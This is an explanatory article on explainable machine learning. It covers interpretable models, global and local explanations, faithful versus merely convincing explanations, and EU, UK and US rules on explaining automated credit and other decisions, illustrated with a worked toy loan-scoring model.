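# Four approaches to explaining machine-learning systems: interpretable models, global explanations, decision-specific explanations and task-specific techniques

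## What are the four approaches to explaining a machine-learning system?

In machine learning, a computer works out a rule from examples instead of a person writing it by hand. Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. The rule is often too complicated for even the engineers who built the system to follow. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make such systems understandable. Engineers need to find faults in them, and some laws require organisations to explain automated decisions. The field's methods fall into four broad groups. A developer can use a model simple enough to read, describe how an opaque model behaves overall, explain one decision at a time, or apply a technique made for one kind of data or task.

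### How a model reaches a decision

A *model* is the function that a computer learns from data. It turns facts about a case, called *features*, into a prediction or a score. *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) starts with about the simplest model possible, which predicts the price of a house from its floor area. The computer draws a straight line through the training data, which are last year's sales, and shifts it until its total distance from the data points, called the *loss*, is as small as possible. The line then gives a predicted price for a new house based on its floor area.

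A lender's model works on the same principle with more features. The examples are past loans, with a record of who repaid, and the output is a *score* that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. To turn scores into decisions, the lender needs a *threshold*, the lowest score at which it will lend. The data do not determine the threshold, so a cautious bank can set it higher than another bank and refuse more people with the same model. The organisation that builds the system (the provider) may be different from the one that uses it to make decisions (the deployer), and the person the decision is about (the affected person) may never deal with the provider.

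Here is a complete, if very small, loan model. Every applicant starts with 100 points. The model takes off 20 for a late payment in the past year and 10 for card use above half the limit. If both apply, it takes off a further 30. It takes off 10 for under two years in the current job. Write L, C and J for the late payment, the card use and the job, each equal to 1 if the mark applies and 0 if it does not. Then

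score = 100 − 20L − 10C − 30(L × C) − 10J

and the lender grants the loan at 70 or more. One applicant has all three marks against her. Her score is 100 − 20 − 10 − 30 − 10 = 30, and the lender refuses her. In the population, 20% of people have a late payment, 40% have high card use and 30% have a short time in the job. The three facts are independent, so knowing one of them about a person gives no clue to the other two.

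This simple formula stands in for a model that nobody can read. Because anyone can read the formula, one can check any explanation of the refusal against it, which the applicant, and often the lender, cannot do with a real system. The extra 30 points mean that a late payment has no single effect. It lowers the score by 20 points for a person with low card use and by 50 for a person with high card use.

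### Why a large model is hard to follow

Such dependencies are everywhere in a large model. Most of the models that people find opaque are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Mostowy describes a small network that reads handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by two layers of 16 neurons and a last layer of 10, one for each digit. Each neuron adds up the signals from the whole previous layer, giving each signal its own weight, and sends on its own signal if the sum is large enough. The network has 12,960 weights, plus 42 numbers that set how large each neuron's sum must be. During training, the computer feeds in an image, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts all of these numbers slightly to improve the result. It repeats this over the whole collection of images until accuracy stops improving.

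Nobody chooses the network's 13,002 numbers, and printing them out would not help much. Mostowy notes that neurons often come to respond to patterns that mean nothing to a person, and that it can be unclear whether such a pattern is useful or nonsense. We can ask whether a straight line fits the points, but even experts do not know the equivalent question to ask about a network.

As Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the term *black-box model* covers two situations. The model's workings may be hidden from the observer, or they may be visible but too complex to follow. Disclosing the workings solves only the first problem.

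Commercial language models have billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports on work at the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies very small networks. The largest network that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding another with 432, which finds the second-largest number in a list of ten, but did not succeed. Their standard is strict, since it roughly requires working out how accurate the network is from the parameters alone, without trying it on samples. Plenty of useful partial knowledge falls short of that standard.

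Researchers disagree about the outlook. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by taking them apart, has moved much of its effort to safety work with nearer-term results. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is far more hopeful, proposing as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a lender would still have to work out from a catalogue of neurons why one woman did not get her loan.

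### The four approaches

An *interpretable model* is simple enough that anyone who sees it, including the lender's staff, a regulator or the applicant, can follow how it reaches each output. A *global explanation* describes how a model behaves over all cases, for a regulator, an auditor or an engineer. A *decision-specific explanation*, also called a local explanation, shows the affected person why the model produced one particular output. A *task-specific technique* works only for one kind of data, model or task. For example, it might mark the parts of a photograph that most influenced the output. Such techniques mainly serve engineers and expert users, such as examiners who compare faces.

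With the toy loan model, the lender could take the first approach by publishing the formula. It could take the second by telling a regulator how far late payments lower scores across all applicants, and the third by telling the refused woman which of her marks lowered her score most. Techniques for images don't apply because the model receives three yes-or-no facts, but they would be relevant if the lender also fed in scanned payslips.

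The approaches serve people with different questions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) contrasts the builder of a system, who wants to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, with the person it judges, who wants to know whether she is being treated fairly and what she could do differently next time. FICO, whose credit score many American lenders use, gives a global explanation by publishing the general weight of each factor. In Mostowy's account, payment history makes up 35% of the score, amounts owed 30% and length of credit history 15%. These weights don't show how late payments affect a particular consumer's score. To find that out, an analyst would take that consumer's file, add or remove a few late payments and see how the score changes.

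Earlier surveys divided the field along other lines. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, began with the question of when the explanation arises. Either people can read the model itself, or a separate method produces an explanation after training, which makes it *post hoc*. They then split the post hoc methods into global and local ones. Mostowy, a year earlier, had used much the same two divisions but wrote "agnostic" for post hoc. That choice invites confusion, because other authors, Mittelstadt among them, call a method model-agnostic if it works on any type of model. A method can easily come after training and still work on only one type of network. Kept apart, the divisions relate to the four approaches like this:

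| Approach | Built in or post hoc | Whole model or one decision | General or specific to one model type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | Built in | Both | Specific to models of simple form |
| Global explanation | Usually post hoc | Whole model | Often general |
| Decision-specific explanation | Usually post hoc | One decision | Often general |
| Task-specific technique | Usually post hoc | Either | Usually specific |

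The four approaches overlap. Phillips and colleagues observe that an interpretable model gives a global explanation when read as a whole and a decision-specific one when a single case is run through it. Ward, in *Interpretability techniques*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, treats every built-in method as global, arguing that a model cannot be simple enough to understand for some decisions and not for others. Logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, can be the lender's actual model or a post hoc imitation of a more complicated one. Analysts can also combine well-chosen explanations of single decisions to explain a whole model. Task-specific techniques can be global or local (decision-specific). Phillips and colleagues class Grad-CAM, which colours the pixels that mattered for one image, as local, and TCAV,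 which tests how far a network relies on a human concept such as a colour, as global.

### Faithful and convincing explanations

Under any of the four approaches, an explanation can be wrong without the recipient noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the main problem was her short time in the job. This sounds sensible, and she may well accept it, but her short time in the job accounted for only 10 of the 70 points she lost. With ten years in the post, she would have scored 40 and still been refused.

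An explanation can be convincing without being faithful to the model's reasoning, and vice versa. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will read well, but they may have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and trusts that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind for that judge.

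An explanation can help people make better decisions without accurately describing what the model did. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) counts usefulness as a third quality, separate from the other two, and an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. A program explains a model's answers by highlighting random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model did.

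Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that asking people whether an explanation looks right can measure only plausibility. Researchers have other tests for faithfulness but disagree about them. Jacovi and Goldberg also caution against accepting the label "interpretable" without checking whether it is true of the model.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. A post hoc explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong about the model for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore see no point in continuing to prove that individual methods are not perfectly faithful, and would rather know for which models, tasks and kinds of case a method is faithful enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare the simplified models that most methods produce to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers at everyday scales but fails at very large and very small ones. Engineers know roughly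 where those limits are, but a loan applicant who receives a simplified account of her refusal may be misled unless someone tells her where the simplification fails.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

A perfectly faithful explanation can still leave the applicant with a grievance. The formula accounts for every point of her score of 30, but it doesn't explain why a late payment and high card use should together take off an extra 30 points. It also cannot show that the late payment really happened or that the lender may lawfully count her time in the job. These questions concern whether the decision was *justified*. Mittelstadt makes the same distinction using the example of a person marked as high risk by a criminal risk score. That person can ask why the system classed her that way and also what makes it morally or legally right to use the system at all.

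An accurate explanation may show that a system reached its decision for a bad reason. Mostowy recounts how an image-recognition network won a competition before researchers found that it recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. The labels were correct, but an accurate account of how the network reached them would have undermined confidence in it. Phillips and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A good justification can also be a false explanation. If the refused applicant has no savings, the lender might defend its refusal on that ground, perhaps with good reason, but this would not explain the decision because the model never received any information about savings.

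People use explanations for both purposes, often without saying which. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists justification and persuasion as one of several uses of human explanations, alongside checking whether the explainer has understood the matter correctly. An organisation under challenge has an obvious interest in giving a persuasive explanation, and it can do so without lying. In Mittelstadt's law school admissions example, a single explanation could point to the model's dependence on ethnicity, entrance exam results or several years of grades. A rejected candidate who hears only about the exam has little reason to suspect discrimination.

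## What do the rules on automated decisions require to be explained?

Several laws limit an organisation's freedom to choose whichever explanation is convenient. They differ on what counts as an explanation and on who must provide it, which may be the lender, the company that calculates the score or the company that built the software. What the refused applicant with a score of 30 can find out therefore depends on where she lives and how far a person took part in the decision.

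### The GDPR and the disputed right to explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

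Three other articles require firms to give people information. Article 13 applies when a firm collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. Article 15 applies when she asks what data the firm holds about her and how it uses them, and the firm normally has a month to answer. All three require, in the same words, that a firm making automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 disclose that fact, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the decisions' significance and likely consequences for the person.

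None of these articles mentions an explanation of the decision, but recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards a person should have. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding by themselves.

Goodman and Flaxman, in a paper first circulated in 2016, wrote that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that the binding text required something weaker. In effect, they separated global explanations from decision-specific ones. A notice under Article 13 is given before any decision is made, so it can only be general, and Article 15 repeats Article 13's wording. They also pointed out that the legislators had considered a binding right to explanation but left it in the non-binding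 recital.

Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if the person receiving it can use it. Article 22 lets her contest a decision, so she needs to know enough to do that. On the first reading, the lender would only have to tell the refused applicant that it scores people on their payment record, card use and employment. On the second, it would have to tell her something about her own 30 points.

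### How the Court of Justice answered

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, dealt with the question in two credit cases. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused a loan after the German credit bureau SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the bureau would not have to tell her.

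*SCHUFA* established who may have to explain an automated decision, but not how much they must explain. The CJEU addressed that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile telephone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic involved, the company told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

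An expert appointed by that court listed what CK should get, including the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted her to see scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result, though it did not adopt the expert's list. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data to reach the specific result, so the explanation must be what the research literature calls faithful,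 as well as clear. If the information CK received differed from the assessment used against her, the company had to explain the difference.

The Court then held that a company does not meet the duty by sending a person "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. It must at least make clear which of the person's data it used. The Court suggested that the Austrian court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation. The refused loan applicant would learn, for instance, that without the late payment she would have scored 80 and got the loan.

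This suggestion leaves room for argument. The Court wrote that the national court "could" find such an account sufficient, but did not say that every company must give one. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment refers to procedure and principles and does not repeat the words about explaining the result. A cautious lender would explain the result as well as the procedure and principles. The objection to formulas was only to complex ones, so four deductions and a pass mark, set out in plain words, might well be an adequate explanation for the applicant in the toy case, although no court has considered anything so simple.

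The remaining obstacle was Austrian law, which as a rule excluded access that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK therefore has no automatic right to the comparison scores her expert wanted, and a judge, rather than CK, may have to check whether the company's explanation is true.

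### Enforcement and the proposal to reword Article 22

All this applies only if the decision was automated in the sense of Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over such decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the case. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts temporarily over suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently over low customer ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Drivers could not earn through the platform while their accounts were blocked. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

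Press reports added that Uber had failed to inform drivers properly. The French statement mentions such a failure only in connection with an earlier fine of €10 million in 2023, but the Dutch authority's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*, also includes it among the 2026 findings. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026) reports that the violations ran from 2018 to 2022. Uber has said that it dropped the policies years ago and will appeal. The published grounds concern missing human review and missing information, so the case gives little guidance on how detailed an explanation has to be.

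In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the conditions under which a firm may automate a significant decision, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to one. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the decision. The change would mainly affect when a firm may automate decisions, rather than what it must explain. It remains a proposal. The Commission's amendments to the EU's AI law, put forward in the same package, passed in July 2026 but did not change the GDPR.

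### A separate right for people who apply for credit

To get an explanation, consumers applying for credit in the EU no longer have to show that the decision was fully automated. Article 18(8) of Consumer Credit Directive 2023/2225 covers any assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers may ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They may also give their own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant, where relevant, that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

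These rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Member states implement the directive through their own laws, so the exact procedure differs between them. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. It helps the applicant in the toy case because the lender cannot escape the duty by having an employee look at her score of 30 before confirming the refusal. Under the GDPR alone, the employee's part in the decision might have become the main point of dispute.

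### The AI Act and the dates that moved

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems somewhat as older laws regulate machinery or medical devices. Most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. One group of these, listed in Annex III, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. The provider must supply most of the required explanation, and must give it to authorities and deployers rather than to the person affected.

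Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, and keep it up to date, so that authorities can judge whether the system complies. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, the training data and the test results. For the toy model, one would expect the documentation to explain why a late payment and high card use together take off an extra 30 points. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the 2026 amendments let companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million use a simplified form, previously open only to smaller firms.

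Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The staff overseeing it must be able to interpret the output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and disregard or override it. A lender's employee who sees only the output "30: refuse" could hardly oversee the system in this way.

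Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people their own right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out that this right covers decisions a deployer makes using output from almost any high-risk system in Annex III, even if the decision is not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters less for consumer loans and for fully automated decisions, which *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers, than for a job applicant whom an employer rejects after a recruiter has looked at a machine's ranking.

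The dates need some care. All of these duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, apart from one provision on guidelines:

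| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, for systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 11, 13 and 14, for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. It is less certain whether anyone can rely on it yet, because it refers to high-risk systems and the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk under Annex III until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

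The other difficulty is Article 111(2), as amended by the European Parliament and Council. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, the article could mean that a lender that keeps an old system unchanged never owes anyone an explanation under Article 86, unless the system is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus's recital on this grace period concerns product design, further units of the same model and certification, which supports a narrower reading. No court has yet ruled on either point.

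The Omnibus postponed Article 26, which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant may therefore have a right to ask about a system that the AI Act does not require the employer to disclose to them.

### Principal reasons in the United States

The American rule for credit is much older and applies whether or not the decision is automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The creditor must give the principal reasons, and can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score or meet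 its internal standards.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a creditor gives must be factors it actually scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how that reason relates to repaying a loan. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice to the applicant in the toy case could therefore read only "late payment in the past year; level of card use". The notice would be accurate, but she would learn nothing about the 30 points she lost for the two marks in combination.

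The commentary suggests selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The creditor then reports the factors on which she falls furthest short. The creditor may use another method if the results are substantially similar. The suggested method suits a traditional scorecard, in which every factor has its own points. It is harder to apply where factors interact, as in the toy model, where the extra 30 points belong to no single factor.

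The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, in 2022, stated that a creditor may not use a model for a decision if the model is too opaque for the creditor to give specific and accurate reasons. The second, in 2023, warned creditors not to tick the closest item on the agency's sample form if it did not reflect the real reason. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit because of what she bought, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

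The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary remained, so lenders must still give specific and accurate principal reasons. The withdrawal removed the agency's public statement that complexity is no defence. Lenders now have somewhat more room to argue about how specific their reasons must be, though it is hard to see how a lender could give an "accurate" reason without knowing what its model did.

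Some states are extending duties of this kind beyond credit. Colorado's first general act on the subject, SB 24-205 of 2024, would have required deployers of AI systems to explain adverse decisions in fields such as employment, housing and lending. They would have had to state the principal reasons for the decision, how and to what degree the system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. They would also have had to let the person correct their data and appeal. Colorado postponed the act and has since revised the scheme in SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

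California's privacy regulator has made rules under the state's consumer privacy law, and businesses already using automated decision technology must comply by the same date. The rules apply where the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about such things as jobs, housing, education, health care or lending. A business must give notice before using the technology. On request, it must tell a person about the logic that produced the output concerning her and how it used that output in the decision, but it need not reveal trade secrets. The rules do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. They may matter little to the loan applicant, because California's privacy law exempts much of the financial data that federal law already covers.

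### The United Kingdom after February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 Articles 22A to 22D, introduced by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced its version of Article 22. The new articles generally permit automated decisions, with safeguards, whereas the old one gave people a general right not to be subject to them. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

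Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When such a decision is significant, Article 22C requires the organisation to give the person affected information about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision. Under Article 22D, the government can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

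Article 22C does not define how much information is enough. The British right of access still covers "meaningful information about the logic involved", the same wording that the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. British courts may take that judgment into account, but it does not bind them. An applicant in Britain can therefore make the same argument as CK, but it is less certain to succeed.

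### The distinct demands

Taken together, the laws demand five different things, which a lender could easily mistake for one:

| What the law demands | Main rules | Who owes it, and to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| The procedure applied | GDPR Articles 13 to 15; Consumer Credit Directive; California's rules | Deployer or scoring company, to the affected person | In general terms when collecting data; in detail on request |
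| The principal reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor, to the applicant | After a refusal, in the notice or on request |
| The system's role | AI Act, Article 86; California's rules | Deployer, to the affected person | On request |
| Documentation | AI Act, Articles 11 and 13 | Provider, to authorities and deployers | Before the system goes on the market, then kept up to date |
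| Grounds to contest | GDPR Article 22; Consumer Credit Directive; UK Article 22C | Deployer or scoring company, to the affected person | After the decision |

In the toy case, each demand calls for different information. Explaining the procedure means describing the scoring formula and the pass mark in plain words. The principal reasons are the late payment and the high card use. The system's role depends on whether the score alone determined the outcome or an employee weighed it against other papers. The documentation would show which past loans the provider used to train the model and how well its scores predicted repayment.

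To contest the refusal, the applicant needs facts that may appear in none of these. Suppose the late payment was a bank's error. The formula would still be correct, the stated reasons would still match what the model did, and the documentation might have no faults. She can win only if she learns which payment the lender counted, its recorded date and whose records it came from, and can present her evidence to someone with the power to change the result.

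## How does an interpretable model explain itself, and does it cost accuracy?

A lender can meet several of these demands at once with an interpretable model. The rule that produces the score is also the explanation, so nobody has to ask whether the explanation is faithful. The developer builds such a model by limiting what training can produce, for example to a short list of rules or a sum of separate terms. Researchers have long argued about whether those limits make the predictions less accurate.

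### Scorecards and whole-number scores

A credit scorecard usually starts as a logistic regression, which has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the applicant repays, p / (1 − p) is the odds of repayment, and the x's are the features. During training, the computer adjusts the constant b and the weights w until past borrowers who repaid get high probabilities and those who defaulted get low ones. Each weight means the same thing for every applicant. With a weight of −0.69, a late payment halves the predicted odds of repayment, whatever else is in the file.

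An analyst turns the weights into points by choosing a scale and rounding. If 20 points represent a halving of the odds, the late payment subtracts 20 points, and a feature with half that weight subtracts 10. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warns that rounding tends not to produce accurate models. The analyst changes each weight slightly without checking how the changes together affect the model.

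A computer can instead search for the whole numbers directly. A program called RiskSLIM looks for points between −10 and 10 that minimise

average logistic loss + λ × number of features used

The logistic loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what happened, and λ sets how much better the fit must become to justify one more feature. With 20 features there are 21²⁰ possible scorecards, too many to try one by one, but the program can rule out most without testing them. Rudin reports that the program solves problems with a moderate number of features in minutes, whereas a doctor who worked with her group had spent months trying to build a score by hand.

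One of the program's scorecards uses only five items to predict whether a person will be arrested within three years of release. Two or more prior arrests add a point, as does release between the ages of 18 and 24, while release at 40 or over subtracts one. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, a total of 1 means 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%.

### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. The loan rule is even shorter as a tree than as a formula. The first question is whether the applicant paid late in the past year. If she didn't, the lender grants the loan. If she did, the second question is whether her card use is above half the limit. The lender refuses the loan if it is and grants it otherwise.

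These two questions give the same decision as the formula for all eight kinds of applicant. The tree doesn't ask about time in the job, because its 10 points never change whether an applicant reaches the pass mark of 70. For example, a late payer with low card use and a new job scores exactly 70 and gets the loan without those points. If the lender raised the pass mark to 80, the tree would need a third question. Unlike the formula, the tree doesn't show how far below the pass mark a refused applicant scored.

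The standard training methods build a tree from the top. The computer finds the question that best separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted, splits the data by the answer, and repeats the process within each group. It never goes back to reconsider an earlier question. As a result, Rudin notes, such a tree can contain 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer programs judge the model as a whole and minimise

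share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ at 0.01, an extra condition has to reduce the errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

A program called CORELS applies this method to *rule lists*, which are chains of "if" and "else if". In under a minute it produced a list of three rules from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin compares the list with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that takes more than 130 inputs and is used in American courts. The two had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. The shorter model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries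 will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is a weak benchmark, however, because experts designed it without machine learning. The comparison shows that three rules can match a product already in use, but it gives little evidence of how they would compare with the best model anyone could train on the same records.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

A tree handles combinations of facts well but divides people abruptly. A plain scorecard gives every feature a fixed weight and ignores combinations. *Generalised additive models* with pairwise terms lift both restrictions and still produce a sum:

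g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

On the left, E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of repayment, and g is a fixed function that converts it to another scale, usually the log odds used in logistic regression. On the right, b is a starting value, each fᵢ is a curve of any shape that gives one feature's contribution, and each fᵢⱼ gives the extra contribution of two features together. A reader can inspect each curve as a graph and each pair's contribution as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

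The loan model has this form, with the score as the right-hand side and a single pairwise term. The whole rule fits in a table:

| Term | When it applies | Points | Refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | Always | +100 | +100 |
| f(L) | Late payment in the past year | −20 | −20 |
| f(C) | Card use above half the limit | −10 | −10 |
| f(J) | Under two years in the current job | −10 | −10 |
| f(L, C) | Late payment and high card use together | −30 | −30 |
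| Score | The lender grants the loan at 70 or more | | 30 |

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues built their curves from very small decision trees. The algorithm fits a tree to one feature, fits more trees to the remaining errors, and adds up each feature's trees to get its curve. It then checks every pair of features for patterns the curves missed, ranks the pairs and keeps the best few. Repeating the training on random resamples of the data and averaging the results makes the curves more reliable and shows how uncertain they are.

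The best-known model of this type today is the *explainable boosting machine*, developed at Microsoft Research. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that both single predictions and the whole model can be explained exactly, because each prediction is the sum of the terms for that person.

### Reasons read from the points

The lender finds the main reasons for a refusal by sorting the applicant's deductions by size. In the toy case, the combination is the largest deduction and the late payment is the second largest.

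Caruana and colleagues do the same with a model that predicts which hospital patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%. The largest contributions to that prediction came from the patient's 40 inpatient visits in total, including 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and four in the past three months. A second patient had almost the same probability for quite different reasons, mainly large doses of chemotherapy and related drugs.

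These contributions add up exactly to the score, but they leave some room for choice. The first patient's four counts overlap, since a visit last month belongs in all of them, and training could have divided the weight among them differently without much effect on the predictions. The 30 points for the combination in the loan model raise a similar problem. The lender could just as well write its rule as

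score = 100 − 50L − 10C + 30 × L × (1 − C) − 10J

This version gives every applicant the same score as before. It takes 50 points off for a late payment and returns 30 if card use is low. Here the refused applicant lost 50 points for the late payment, and her card use counted for no more than her job. The commentary on Regulation B suggests a comparison with average applicants, which ranks the factors in yet another order. She falls 16 points short of the average on late payments, 7 on her job and 6 on card use. These figures don't yet assign the 30 points to any factor.

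A lender that can choose between these versions of the formula can partly control which reasons come first. It could avoid this problem by listing "a late payment together with high card use" as a separate reason, which is true however the lender writes the formula.

### The model that made asthma look safe

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

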